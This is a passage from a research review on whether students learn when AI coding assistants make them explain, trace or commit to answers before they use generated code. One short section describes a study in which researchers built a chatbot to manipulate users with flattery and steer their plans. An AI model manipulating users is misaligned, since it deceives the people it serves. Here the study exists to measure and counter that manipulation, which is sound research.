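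One group of trainees answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise, while another saw the recommendation together with the scenario. Half of the recommendations were misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who answered first chose both the right plan and the right rationale 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice from the start. They also copied the misleading recommendation in full less often (25.8% vs. 46.8%).

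When the AI's advice was good, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval does not rule out a real drop in scores.

Both groups had to select a rationale, so that requirement can't explain why the trainees who answered first did better. Yan's result is good evidence for having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but it doesn't show what the rationale contributed.

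The benefit again depends on the AI's error rate. Given the scores Yan reports, answering first would raise the total score by about 8 percentage points when half of the advice is misleading and by about 3 points when a quarter is. If only one recommendation in twenty were misleading, the gain would disappear.

Details of the design also matter. In another of their face-matching experiments, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people decide first, then showed them the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. When it did, they changed their minds about 44% of the time. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, about the same as when people saw the AI's answer from the start.

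On pairs the AI had judged wrongly, participants who saw its verdict only when it disagreed with theirs did worse than people who saw it from the start. Kokje and colleagues attribute this to cases where the participant and the AI had made the same mistake, so the software displayed nothing to prompt a second look. In a programming course, if an assistant stepped in only when its code disagreed with the student's, mistakes they shared could go unnoticed in the same way unless the student also ran tests.

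### Asking people to put something into words

A few newer experiments have required people to respond to an AI's output, which is closer to what an explanation gate does. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to manipulate them, for example through flattery. People who got no warning went along with the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, the researchers detected no benefit over having no warning.

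Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers suggest that composing a reply may take up attention that people need to examine the message, but they didn't measure attention. If they are right, requiring students to explain code in writing could distract them from reading it closely, at least when the aim is to catch a mistake.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) describes a similar problem in a diabetes management task. Asking people for feedback and having the AI ask them questions encouraged deeper reflection but may have lowered their performance. The researchers attribute this to the extra mental effort and to closer scrutiny of the AI, which reduced trust in it.

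Ghosh and colleagues had more success with questions about the AI's plan. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. A comparison group was asked no questions.

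The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and they didn't increase mental load. Combining them with the other kind had no clear advantage and may have been worse. To answer the questions about assumptions, people had to think about the content of the AI's output, which makes this experiment closer to an explanation gate than anything Buçinca and colleagues tested. But asking what a plan assumes directs people to where it might be wrong, whereas a student can accurately explain each line of a function without noticing that it fails on an empty list.

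## Do students learn more when they must engage with generated code before using it?

A student who misses such a mistake might still learn from explaining the code. Kazemitabaar and colleagues built seven techniques that make students work with generated code before using it, including one that requires written explanations. In two studies published in 2025, they measured how well students learning about data structures could later write similar code without AI. In the first study, students who had used some of the techniques scored well above students who simply received the code, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. The second study found no clear advantage.

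Students may not read an explanation if a tool only displays it. *Flowcode* (2026) describes a programming environment for creative computing courses that presents generated explanations in a format meant to slow learners down. Users often bypassed the explanations and edited the generated code directly.

### Seven ways to make a student work with the code

Most of the techniques adapt established teaching methods, and five computer science educators helped refine the prototypes. Each technique fills the screen, and the student can't use the code in the editor until the activity is over.

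| Technique | What the student does | When the finished code appears |
|---|---|---|
| Guided-Write-Over | Types over each line, with explanations alongside | As faint text to type over |
| Solve-Code-Puzzle | Puts scrambled lines in order and indents them | After the puzzle |
| Verify-and-Review | Finds and fixes three or four errors planted by the AI | After the repairs |
| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | Turns an outline of the solution into working Python | After the student has written it |
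| Explain-before-Usage | Answers written questions about parts of the code | Before the questions |
| Lead-and-Reveal | Works out what the program must do next | One line at a time, after each answer |
| Trace-and-Predict | Steps through a run of the code and predicts values | Before the predictions |

Suppose a student asks for a Python function that cancels neighbouring pairs of identical letters, so that "abbc" becomes "ac". The solution might use a stack, which is a list where the program adds and removes items only at the end:

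```python
def cancel_pairs(word):
    stack = []
    for letter in word:
        if stack and stack[-1] == letter:
            stack.pop()
        else:
            stack.append(letter)
    return "".join(stack)
```

With Explain-before-Usage, the student sees all of this immediately. The software then highlights an important part, perhaps the line beginning with "if", and asks why the program checks that the stack isn't empty. A good answer would be that an empty stack has no last letter, so looking for one would cause an error. A language model scores the answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy and completeness and gives feedback. The student has up to three tries at each question, and after the third the software shows the correct answer. After three to five questions, the student can use the code.

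This technique is the closest of the seven to an explanation gate, but it is more lenient because a student who fails every question still gets the code. It draws partly on research in which students who were good at explaining code were also good at writing it. That link doesn't show that practice at explaining code makes students better at writing it, since strong programmers are probably good at both.

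With Lead-and-Reveal, the student starts with no code on the screen. In the first version, the student works through the solution by answering multiple-choice questions. For example, the student might have to choose what the program should compare each new letter with, where the right answer is the last letter on the stack. The line that makes this comparison then appears, with a note on how it contributes to the solution. This continues until the whole function is visible. Lead-and-Reveal is a commit-first design applied to each step instead of to the whole answer.

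Trace-and-Predict shows the finished function with a sample input, such as "abbc". The student steps forwards and backwards through the run and watches the variables change. At some difficult points, the student must predict a value before continuing. When the program reaches the second "b", for example, the stack holds "a" and "b", and the student would have to predict that only "a" remains after the next line. Again, the answer appears after the third try.

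### The first study

The 82 students in the first study came from one data structures course at a large public university. More than half used AI tools such as ChatGPT for programming at least once a week. Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave them five multiple-choice questions on tracing code and used the scores to form eight groups of ten or eleven students, with similar ability across groups. Seven groups each used one technique. The eighth, the baseline group, received the code and a detailed explanation straight away and could study them as much or as little as they liked.

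In a two-hour session, the students did a warm-up and then four exercises with the AI, two about stacks and two about queues, in which items leave in the order they arrived. The exercises were meant to be slightly too hard for the students to do alone. Everyone who worked on an exercise received the same solution, which the researchers had prepared. The students then wrote two programs from scratch without AI, with up to 20 minutes for each. Both programs closely resembled exercises they had just done.

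On this unassisted test, the baseline group averaged 31.5 out of 100 and the Lead-and-Reveal group averaged 58.3. Solve-Code-Puzzle and Trace-and-Predict tied for second at 54.1. The researchers report the average for Explain-before-Usage only in a chart, but they rank it below these three techniques, so it can't have been higher than about 54. They also describe the baseline average as nearly the lowest, which implies that at least one technique did worse than no technique.

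The study can't establish that any of the seven techniques raised scores, although a real gain of 27 points would transform a programming course. If none of the techniques worked, testing all seven at the usual threshold of p = .05 would still have up to about a 30% chance of producing at least one apparent success. To allow for this, the researchers divided .05 by seven and required a p-value below .007. Lead-and-Reveal had a p-value of .058, the code puzzle .108 and Trace-and-Predict .123, so all three missed even the usual threshold.

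The published estimate for Lead-and-Reveal implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 55 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to very large. The interval is wide because the groups were small and scores within them varied a great deal. In a group of ten, one student who scores 100 instead of 0 raises the average by ten points.

All seven comparisons also used the same baseline group. If those 11 students happened to be weaker than their tracing scores suggested, or had a bad day, every technique would look better than it was. The fact that several techniques beat the baseline is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had its own comparison group.

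Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that the study had too few participants to reliably detect the effects they were looking for. They calculate that 153 students would have given a 90% chance of detecting differences of the size they observed. Small studies often overestimate differences, though, so detecting smaller, more realistic ones would require even more students.

Students using the techniques took longer, averaging 15 minutes with Lead-and-Reveal, 17 with Guided-Write-Over (typing over the code) and nearly 18 with the puzzle, compared with about 10 in the baseline group. Some of the improvement in scores, if real, could have come from spending longer with the code. But time doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because Guided-Write-Over took almost as long as the puzzle and the researchers associate it with lower performance. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, too, people who typed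 out the assistant's code did little better than those who pasted it.

The researchers also used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Students rated Verify-and-Review as more frustrating than the baseline (72.7 vs. 46.7 out of 100). They rated Interactive-Pseudo-Code and Guided-Write-Over as more physically demanding, presumably because of the typing. Only the Interactive-Pseudo-Code result (60.0 vs. 36.4, p = .005) meets the study's significance threshold of .007. The researchers found no meaningful added load from Lead-and-Reveal or Trace-and-Predict, but they describe Explain-before-Usage as mentally taxing and of limited help in promoting deeper problem-solving.

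Students who had to engage with the generated code also ran it less often after receiving it. The baseline group ran it 3.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for students who had used Trace-and-Predict and 0.3 times for those who had used Interactive-Pseudo-Code. The researchers suggest this was because these students had already seen the code run during the activity. Running it less would be harmless in this study, because every solution was correct. But if an assistant sometimes makes mistakes, a student who has just spent several minutes working through a function might feel too sure of it to test it on new inputs.

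### The second study

For the second study, Kazemitabaar and colleagues kept Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict and made both more demanding. In the new Lead-and-Reveal, students described the next step in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and a language model pointed out anything missing. In the new Trace-and-Predict, students answered questions about whole blocks of code, such as loops, instead of single lines. After predicting a value, they also had to answer written questions, taken from Explain-before-Usage, about the purpose of the highlighted code.

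The 42 participants came from a similar course in a different semester. Each used both techniques and the baseline, one per topic, across three topics: queues, stacks and double-ended queues, which allow items to enter and leave at both ends. The researchers varied which technique went with which topic so that no technique always had the easiest topic. Comparing students with themselves removes much of the noise from differences in ability, which was a serious problem in the first study.

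After a break, the students completed two programs for each topic without AI, filling in three to five important lines that the researchers had deleted.

| | Baseline | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the unassisted test | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Average time with the technique | 7.8 min | 14.3 min | 20.9 min |
| Average workload rating (out of 100) | 58.9 | 59.6 | 67.1 |
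| Accuracy on the technique's own questions | – | 58% | 76% |

The differences in test scores were not statistically significant (p = .150). Lead-and-Reveal, which had led the first study, scored slightly below the baseline, although it took 1.82 times as long. Trace-and-Predict had the highest average, 6.7 points above the baseline, but this lead may be due to chance. It also took 2.66 times as long as the baseline, and students found it more demanding, especially in time pressure. Even if the lead is real, the comparison doesn't show that tracing was a good use of the time, because a student who received the code immediately would have had 13 minutes left for another exercise.

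The large gap in the first study may never have existed, but features of the second study could also have hidden a real effect. The students were confident in Python and eager to learn how to design algorithms, and they shared their screens with an experimenter. Students like these, under observation, may study generated code carefully even when nothing forces them to. Each student also tried all three methods in one sitting. Someone who had just worked through a queue problem step by step might approach the next solution the same way, even in the baseline condition, which would narrow the differences between methods.

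The test was different too. Filling in missing lines gives students a structure to work from, whereas writing a program from scratch makes them plan it. Lead-and-Reveal is mostly practice at planning, so it might help more with writing from scratch. But the designers also changed the technique between the studies, so the results don't show whether the new test, the revised technique or chance caused the difference in results.

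Kazemitabaar and colleagues name limited exposure as another possible reason, since each student used each technique for only one warm-up and one main exercise. A technique that takes weeks to change how students read code would appear to have no benefit after half an hour. Both studies tested students on the same day as the exercises, so neither measured what they would remember a week later.

The second study offers modest support for explanation gates, since the technique with the highest average asked students to explain finished code. However, students answered an average of about 3.7 explanation questions alongside 8.3 predictions, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. Researchers would have to test explaining by itself to find out what it contributes, as *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) later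 did with a plugin called VibeCheck.

### Did Lead-and-Reveal help students judge their own ability?

The second study's main positive claim is about self-assessment. Students can follow generated code easily and wrongly assume they could have written it. A technique that corrected this illusion of learning could be useful even if it didn't raise test scores, because students would know when they needed more practice.

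After the main exercise on each topic, students rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that they could write, change or extend similar code without AI. The correlation between these ratings and scores on the unassisted test was .26 for Lead-and-Reveal (p = .017), .16 for the baseline (p = .136) and .15 for Trace-and-Predict (p = .171). Kazemitabaar and colleagues conclude that Lead-and-Reveal improved the match between perceived and actual ability.

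The numbers don't support that conclusion. Two correlations don't necessarily differ just because only one is statistically significant. The researchers needed to test the difference between .26 and .16 to claim an improvement, but they don't report such a test. A rough calculation that treats the correlations as independent gives a p-value of about .5 for that difference, so a gap this large would be unsurprising if the techniques were equally good.

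Even the correlation for Lead-and-Reveal is shaky. The researchers made three comparisons, so they divided the .05 threshold by three and rounded the result, .0167, to .017, which is also the p-value they obtained. The reported p-values also fit 84 data points better than 42, so the analysis seems to have counted each student's two test programs as separate observations. Two scores from one student aren't independent, and a correlation of .26 among 42 students would have a p-value of about .10.

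A correlation is also a limited measure of self-knowledge. It rises when more confident students score higher, even if they all overestimate their scores. If every student expected to score exactly 30 points more than they did, the correlation would be perfect. And a correlation of .26 is weak, so a teacher would have little idea which students could manage without AI.

Lead-and-Reveal had the highest average in the first study but the lowest of the three in the second, and neither result was statistically significant. The abstract nevertheless says that the results "highlight the most effective technique", meaning Lead-and-Reveal. The technique is still a reasonable candidate for a larger trial, mainly because students rated it as no more demanding than the baseline, although it took nearly twice as long.

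Later papers tend to repeat the abstract's interpretation. *Editrail* (2026) calls step-by-step guidance before the solution appears "particularly effective at fostering learning". *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict with the best balance between learning and mental effort. A third paper, on the coding assistant LeetCoach, describes both techniques as "shown to enhance skill transfer to similar tasks", but neither study showed this.

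### Before or after the code appears

Unlike an explanation gate, Lead-and-Reveal has students answer questions before they see the code. This lets them practise finding the solution, but they may have to guess.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues designed their second study partly to compare the two approaches. In the first study, the averages were close, at 58.3 for Lead-and-Reveal, which questions students before showing them the code, and 54.1 for Trace-and-Predict, which shows the code first. In the second study, Trace-and-Predict had the higher average, 64.3 to 55.0. Together, these results give no reason to prefer either approach.

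Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict also don't isolate the effect of timing, because they use different questions. In Lead-and-Reveal, students say what a program should do next, while in Trace-and-Predict they say what existing code will do with particular values. A fair test would give two groups the same questions, one group before seeing the code and the other after. This wouldn't work for every question, since students can't predict a variable's value in a program they haven't seen, but they could explain the purpose of the next step either before or after seeing the code.

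Students got 58% of answers right with Lead-and-Reveal, compared with 76% with Trace-and-Predict, although they found Lead-and-Reveal less demanding. The researchers take this as a sign that Lead-and-Reveal challenged students productively, which is possible. It could also mean that students sometimes had to guess which solution the AI was using, as one participant in the first study complained. For example, a student asked how to cancel pairs of letters might sensibly suggest scanning the word repeatedly and deleting pairs until none remained, which works but isn't the next line of a solution that uses a stack.

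Asking first has another disadvantage when the generated code is wrong. A student who can see the code can at least run it and look for mistakes, but one who is led through a faulty solution line by line might learn its mistakes. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest running the code against test cases first and asking questions only if it passes. An assistant for an introductory course could easily do this, because the teacher usually has tests for each exercise.

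Some newer designs start from the student's solution, which avoids the problem of guessing at the AI's. *A Plan-Tracing Interface for AI-Supported Algorithm Planning* (2026) has students write a plan in ordinary language and work through it by hand on a sample input before writing any code. The AI then comments on the plan. In the pairs example, the student who wanted to scan the word repeatedly could trace that idea on "abba" and discover that removing the two "b"s creates a new pair. The trace also gives the AI better evidence of what the student means than the written plan alone.

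### Withholding the solution altogether

LeetCoach goes further than any of the seven techniques by refusing to provide a complete solution. Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues, in *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, present it as a cognitive forcing strategy for programming students. They instructed an open model, Google's Gemma 3, to respond with questions and concepts and give only small, isolated examples of Python syntax. If a student demands the code, the assistant gives a hint instead. For example, if a student's program fails on a list containing negative numbers, the assistant might ask the student to think about how those numbers affect the running total.

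Their 2026 pilot had 19 participants, of whom nine counted as novices because they got fewer than half of a set of basic questions right. Each person solved three problems on the same topic, with about ten minutes for each. They had the chat assistant only for the second, which was slightly harder than the others. The researchers measured how many test cases each program passed, and calculated improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

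gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

On this measure, a student who goes from passing 40% of the tests to passing 70% has a gain of 0.5, which is half the distance to a perfect score. While the assistant was available, the novices gained 0.06 on average and the advanced students' scores fell slightly. On the third problem, without the chat, the novices improved much more and nearly caught up with the advanced students, who passed more than 80% of the tests throughout. Both groups also tested their code fewer times before submitting it. None of these improvements was statistically significant.

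The larger problem is that the pilot had no control group, so nobody solved the second problem with an ordinary chatbot or without help. The novices could have improved just because they had already solved two problems on the same topic. The third problem could also have been easier, since no expert had checked that the problems were equally difficult. Tran-Le and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and call for a randomised trial. But they also write of "durable learning", even though the final test came directly after the problem on which students had help.

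It's also unclear whether the final test was fully unassisted. The platform has a second AI feature, which turns pseudocode or rough ideas into working Python. The researchers say the chat was restricted to the second problem, but they don't say the same of this feature. If it remained available, the third problem tested whether students could work out a solution, but not whether they could write it in Python.

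Other researchers have compared assistants that withhold solutions with assistants that don't, and their results are mixed. According to *Knowledge Markers* (2026), Bassner and colleagues gave students a programming task with no AI, with a tutor called Iris that advises without revealing the solution, or with a general-purpose chatbot. Both AI groups did better on the exercise and felt less frustrated than the group without AI, but neither learned more or understood the material better. *Knowledge Markers* also describes a 24-person experiment that found learning gains over a baseline condition.

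A much larger experiment outside programming gives more favourable evidence. Bastani and colleagues, whose work Kazemitabaar and colleagues summarise, compared three groups among nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. After losing access to the AI, students who had used an unrestricted version did worse than those who had never had it. Students whose AI had safeguards for learning avoided this decline. By this account, the safeguards prevented harm, but this does not show that using AI with them is better for learning than ordinary practice.

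In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) made the kind of comparison that the LeetCoach pilot lacked. They randomly assigned computer science students to build a small web game with one of two assistants, and analysed results from 54 students. One assistant was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so the student had to write the program. Afterwards, the students answered up to 12 questions about their own code.

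Students who used the agent finished faster and produced more accurate games, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They could review each edit and read a summary of the agent's work, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the gap. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because half of the questions asked students to recognise pieces of their own code, and people remember what they have written themselves. The gap also appeared on questions about the purpose of a piece of code, but not on questions about how the website would behave if the code changed.

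The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their games, and everyone now used the chatbot. Those who had started with the agent did slightly better because they were building on more accurate code. Once Balepur and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the original game, those students did worse. Having to write the code seems to have prepared students better for changing it, but in practice the more accurate starting code made up for what the agent's users hadn't understood.

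Among the students who used the agent, those who pasted in their prompts and accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code less well. As in Shen and Tamkin's trial, people chose how to use the AI, so this link may not be causal.

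## Does blocking code until it is explained preserve the ability to repair it?

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sreecharan Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the most direct test of an explanation gate so far. Novices built a web application with an AI assistant, and some couldn't add its code to their project until a second AI model accepted their explanation of it. When the novices later had to repair the application without AI, 62% of those who had been required to explain the code succeeded, compared with 23% of those who had used the same assistant freely. The gate as a whole probably worked, but it's less clear that the explaining was what helped.

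### How the gate worked

Sankaranarayanan recruited 53 undergraduates in computer science or related subjects and 25 people who had finished an intensive coding course within the past year. All 78 could write a loop and a function in JavaScript, but none had worked professionally with React, a framework for building web pages. They had up to 90 minutes to build a React application where students could log in, browse a course catalogue, enrol, and see a warning if two courses overlapped.

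He randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups. The manual group had React's documentation but no AI. The unrestricted group had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the sidebar of their code editor and could merge its code into a file with one click. The gate group had the same editor and assistant, plus a plugin called VibeCheck.

When at least two lines or 50 characters were inserted into a file at once, VibeCheck treated the text as probably AI-generated. It then opened a window that blocked the editor and prompted the participant to explain the "causal logic" of the code and how it handled state updates. In React, "state" is the data a page holds at a given moment, such as the list of courses a student has picked.

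The plugin sent the answer to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more unlocked the code. Otherwise, the model returned two or three questions meant to lead the participant towards the missing idea without revealing it, and the participant tried again. This repeated until an answer passed. If a participant tried to bypass the window by editing the file directly, the plugin reversed the edit.

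The scale comes from the SOLO taxonomy, an educational scheme that grades answers by how well they connect ideas. Sankaranarayanan gives a sample answer for each of the five scores, all about the code that enrols a student in a course.

| Score | What the answer does | Sample answer, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes what the user sees or repeats the code | Clicking the new button puts the course on the list |
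| 2 | Picks out one relevant part without connecting it to the others | A function sends the course ID to the database, and then the page changes |
| 3 | Explains cause and effect | The program waits for the database to confirm before changing the list, so the two can't disagree |
| 4 | Begins to consider what might go wrong | Error handling keeps old data off the page if the server call fails, but a timeout might still cause trouble |
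| 5 | Covers failures and the wider design | The page changes first and goes back if the request fails, so it ends up matching the database |

The sample answers that score 2 and 3 both mention the message to the database and the change to the page, but only the answer that scores 3 explains why one has to wait for the other.

On average, participants encountered the gate 6.6 times, about once for each main part of the application, and needed 2.4 attempts to pass each time. In 85 of the 172 encounters, they passed on the second attempt, after one round of guiding questions. Of the rejected answers, 62% just repeated the participant's request to the AI or the names of variables.

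### Building the application, then repairing it

| | Manual | Unrestricted AI | AI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 12 automated tests of the application | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average time spent building | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Average time spent writing, reading or explaining code | 88.4 min | 18.5 min | 36.3 min |
| Repaired the application without AI | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

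Both AI groups built much better applications than the manual group, and the difference between the two AI groups wasn't statistically significant (p = .64). The gate therefore seems to have done little harm to quality, although the published averages are compatible with a true loss of up to about 8 points. The work took a third longer with the gate, and participants spent a median of 14.2 minutes at it.

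A working application is weak evidence that its builder understands it. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar program with and without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They found that finishing the task didn't reliably indicate understanding. The students who understood more kept going back to inspect and revise the code.

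To test understanding separately, Sankaranarayanan switched off both the AI and the gate as soon as the building phase ended, then put a bug into every participant's project. In simplified form, the change looked like this:

```javascript
// Before
const reply = await fetch("/enroll");
if (reply.ok) showCourse(); else undo();

// After
const reply = fetch("/enroll");
showCourse();
```

The first version sends a request to the server, and the word "await" makes the program pause until the server replies. The page shows the new course only if the server has accepted it. The second version shows the course immediately, whether or not the server has saved it. If the server hasn't saved it, the user sees no problem until they refresh the page and the course disappears.

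Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it by hand. In the unrestricted group 77% failed, compared with 39% in the gate group. The difference of 38 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 63 points, so the true benefit could be modest or very large. The paper reports a test of all three groups together, but not one of the two AI groups alone. The counts give a p-value of about .01 for that comparison, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

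According to Sankaranarayanan, the unrestricted group mostly looked for the fault in the wrong place, focusing on the visible parts of the page, such as buttons, instead of the code that fetches and saves data.

The evidence is less clear on whether the gate fully preserved the ability to repair code. The gate group's success rate was 8 points below the manual group's, with a confidence interval from 33 points worse to 18 points better. The manual group is also an awkward benchmark because its participants had met only 42% of the requirements on average when their time ran out. Sankaranarayanan says that automated tests had confirmed working enrolment code for everyone in the two AI groups, but doesn't say this of the manual group. Anyone whose enrolment code was unfinished would have faced a different repair, perhaps in a much smaller program.

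The six people who succeeded after unrestricted use had averaged 4.2 requests for explanation during the building phase, such as asking the assistant why it had used a particular React feature, compared with 0.4 among the 20 who failed. As in Shen and Tamkin's trial, though, participants chose whether to ask, so the questions may not have caused their success. The comparison between the gate and unrestricted groups doesn't have this weakness, because assignment to the groups was random.

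Sankaranarayanan also combines the two phases into a single figure for what he calls epistemic debt, the gap between how complex a program is and how well its developer understands it:

epistemic debt = average score of the applications − percentage of people who repaired them

By this formula, the debt was 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3 points with unrestricted use, 89.1 − 61.5 = 27.6 points with the gate, and −4.0 points for the manual group. These figures are hard to interpret because the formula subtracts a share of people from a share of automated tests. An easier bug would have lowered every group's debt even if nobody had understood their program any better, so the repair counts alone are more informative.

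### The gate asked about the part that later broke

To fix the bug, participants had to notice that the program no longer waited for the server before updating the page. The gate included the same question about state updates for every piece of code, and the sample answer that scores 3 describes the step that the bug removed. Many people in the gate group had probably described this mechanism in the previous two hours.

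Participants' accounts fit this explanation. In the gate group, 64% of those who fixed the bug said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look, although 72% of the group had at first found it annoying or an obstacle. One participant said the window "made me realize I didn't actually know why the state was updating".

The match between question and bug makes it more believable that explaining the code helped, because it suggests how it could have. But it also makes the result harder to generalize to other repairs. The application also had a rule for detecting overlapping courses, which had to treat back-to-back classes correctly. If the bug had been there, a question about state updates might not have helped much. A better test would give each participant several bugs, including some in parts of the program that the gate's question didn't cover.

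Sankaranarayanan anticipates a different objection, that the repair task measures debugging skill instead of understanding. He replies that participants only had to restore something their own code had contained minutes earlier. This defence is reasonable for the two AI groups, which should also have had similar debugging skill because he assigned participants at random.

### Explaining, tutoring or extra time

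The gate group wrote explanations, answered guiding questions when an explanation fell short, and spent longer on the code, none of which the unrestricted group had to do. Sankaranarayanan thinks the explaining was mainly responsible but concedes the friction itself may have contributed.

The gate group spent nearly twice as long as the unrestricted group writing, reading or explaining code. Most of the extra time was at the gate, since subtracting the median of 14 minutes spent there leaves about 22 minutes, not much more than the unrestricted group's 18.5. Anyone who spends another quarter of an hour on a program before repairing it might do better, whatever they do with the time.

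To test whether explaining code helps learners repair it, beyond the extra time they spend on it, researchers would need a comparison group that spends equally long on the code without explaining it. Each person in this group could be paired with someone who must explain the code, and the plugin would lock each piece of code for as long as the partner took to unlock it. The comparison group could read the code while they waited but would not write anything. If they repaired the bug as often as the group that explained the code, the explanations and guiding questions would be unnecessary.

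One more group would be needed to separate the effect of explaining from the effect of tutoring. Its members would write a single explanation of each piece of code and get no score or feedback, with waiting time again matched. Any advantage this group had over the group that only waits would come from explaining, and any further advantage of the full gate would come from the scoring and guiding questions.

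Such an experiment would have to be much larger than this one. For example, it would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 62% and 42%.

### What research on self-explanation suggests

Earlier research gives some idea of how the missing groups might do. In many subjects, learners who explain material to themselves usually do better on a test soon afterwards than learners who only study it. The advantage tends to be smaller when the comparison group is given an explanation. Many of the studies don't report how long each group spent on the material.

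*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) pooled the studies on mathematics. Prompting learners to explain produced small to moderate immediate gains in how well they understood concepts, carried out procedures and applied those procedures to new problems. The gains were larger when learners had help to produce good explanations, which favours a gate that returns guiding questions over one that only blocks the code. There was much less evidence of benefits in classrooms or after a delay.

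A randomised trial separated explaining from guidance more directly. In *A Comparative Study of Free Self-Explanations and Socratic Tutoring Explanations*, Tamang, Alshaikh and colleagues divided 105 computer science students into three groups to study six short Java programs. One group only predicted each program's output. Another first typed an explanation of the program in their own words, and the third answered guiding questions about it. All the students then saw the correct output. In tests before and after the exercise, they predicted the output of similar programs.

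Students who only made predictions gained 5% of the possible improvement, those who wrote free explanations gained 30%, and those who answered guiding questions gained 59%. All three groups started at about 3.4 out of 6 and finished at 3.6, 4.2 and 4.8. Writing explanations and answering guiding questions both seem to have helped. However, students moved on once they had submitted their answers, so those with more to write probably spent longer on each program, and the extra time could explain part of the differences.

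Tamang and colleagues also closely read ten students' free explanations and counted 19 inferences, such as a link between one line and an earlier one. Four students who had scored well on the first test made 18 of them, and one of the five weaker students made the other. Without prompting, many beginners may therefore describe code without connecting its parts, which would score a 1 or a 2 at Sankaranarayanan's gate. His guiding questions may have been most useful for getting people past this kind of answer.

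Rus, Akhuseyinoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting for Free Self-Explanations Promotes Better Code Comprehension*, likewise found that students predicted the output of programs better when the software prompted them to explain the code first. The researchers tested this on the same examples the students explained, so the result is more about understanding that code than learning to handle new code.

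An earlier tutoring system, DeepCodeTutor, used almost the same loop as VibeCheck, but the code was not generated. Students explained a Java program, and the software scored their explanation by its similarity to an expert's. They could move on if they scored at least 0.5 out of 1; otherwise, the system asked guiding questions that gradually revealed more of the answer. In *Exploring The Effectiveness of Reading vs. Tutoring For Enhancing Code Comprehension*, Oli, Banjade and colleagues randomly assigned 90 university students to use this system or to read the same programs with the expert explanations alongside.

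Among students who used the tutor, those who began with little knowledge gained significantly more than those who began with a lot. Prior knowledge made no such difference among students who only read. An explanation gate may therefore be most useful to beginners, and a course might reasonably remove it for students who already explain their code well. Sankaranarayanan similarly suggests a gate that requires less as the learner improves.

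The best evidence on the time that explaining takes comes from mathematics. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Less, Explain More*, gave 92 adults 60 minutes each to practise calculus problems. After solving each problem, one group wrote an explanation of the answer, which an AI model scored and commented on. Another group chose an explanation from a menu, and a control group went straight to the next problem. Those who wrote explanations got through substantially fewer problems.

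All three groups improved, and their final test scores didn't differ significantly. Some test problems couldn't be solved because a necessary fact was missing. On these, people who had practised writing explanations scored 11.9 percentage points higher than the control group for their explanations (p = .030), but they weren't significantly more likely to choose the right answer (p = .183). Their explanations might have improved partly because they learned what earned a high score, since an AI model scored explanations on the same scale during practice and on the test.

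*Is self-explanation worth the time?* (McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012) compared self-explanation with solving extra problems for roughly the same time. According to Chen and colleagues, the advantage of explaining disappeared once the other group could use the time for more practice. Explaining may still be useful, since people in the calculus experiment who explained their answers learned about as much from fewer problems. But the results suggest that part of the gate's apparent benefit came from the additional 16 minutes.

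### Is explaining code to an AI a form of teaching?

Sankaranarayanan calls the gate a "teach-back" and bases it partly on research in which students learn by teaching a computer character. *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching* (2018), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that people who studied in order to teach learned more than people who just studied, by 0.35 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.56 standard deviations for people who also went on to teach.

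*Learning by teaching* (Fiorella, 2023) distinguishes three sources of benefit: preparing the material, explaining it and interacting with the learner. The gate clearly includes explaining. It may also include some preparation, because people who have seen the window once know it will appear again and may read the next piece of code more carefully before they try to insert it.

The guiding questions also provide some interaction, which Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, proposes as a reason learning by teaching works better in some studies than in others. However, a pupil asks questions because they don't understand something, and the teacher may feel responsible for helping them. Sankaranarayanan instructed GPT-4o to act as a teaching assistant who checks whether the student understands. The participant is therefore more like a student in an oral exam than a teacher, so the research on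 self-explanation is a better guide to what the gate can do. A designer who wanted the benefits of teaching could have the AI play a confused classmate instead, though still nobody would really need the explanation.

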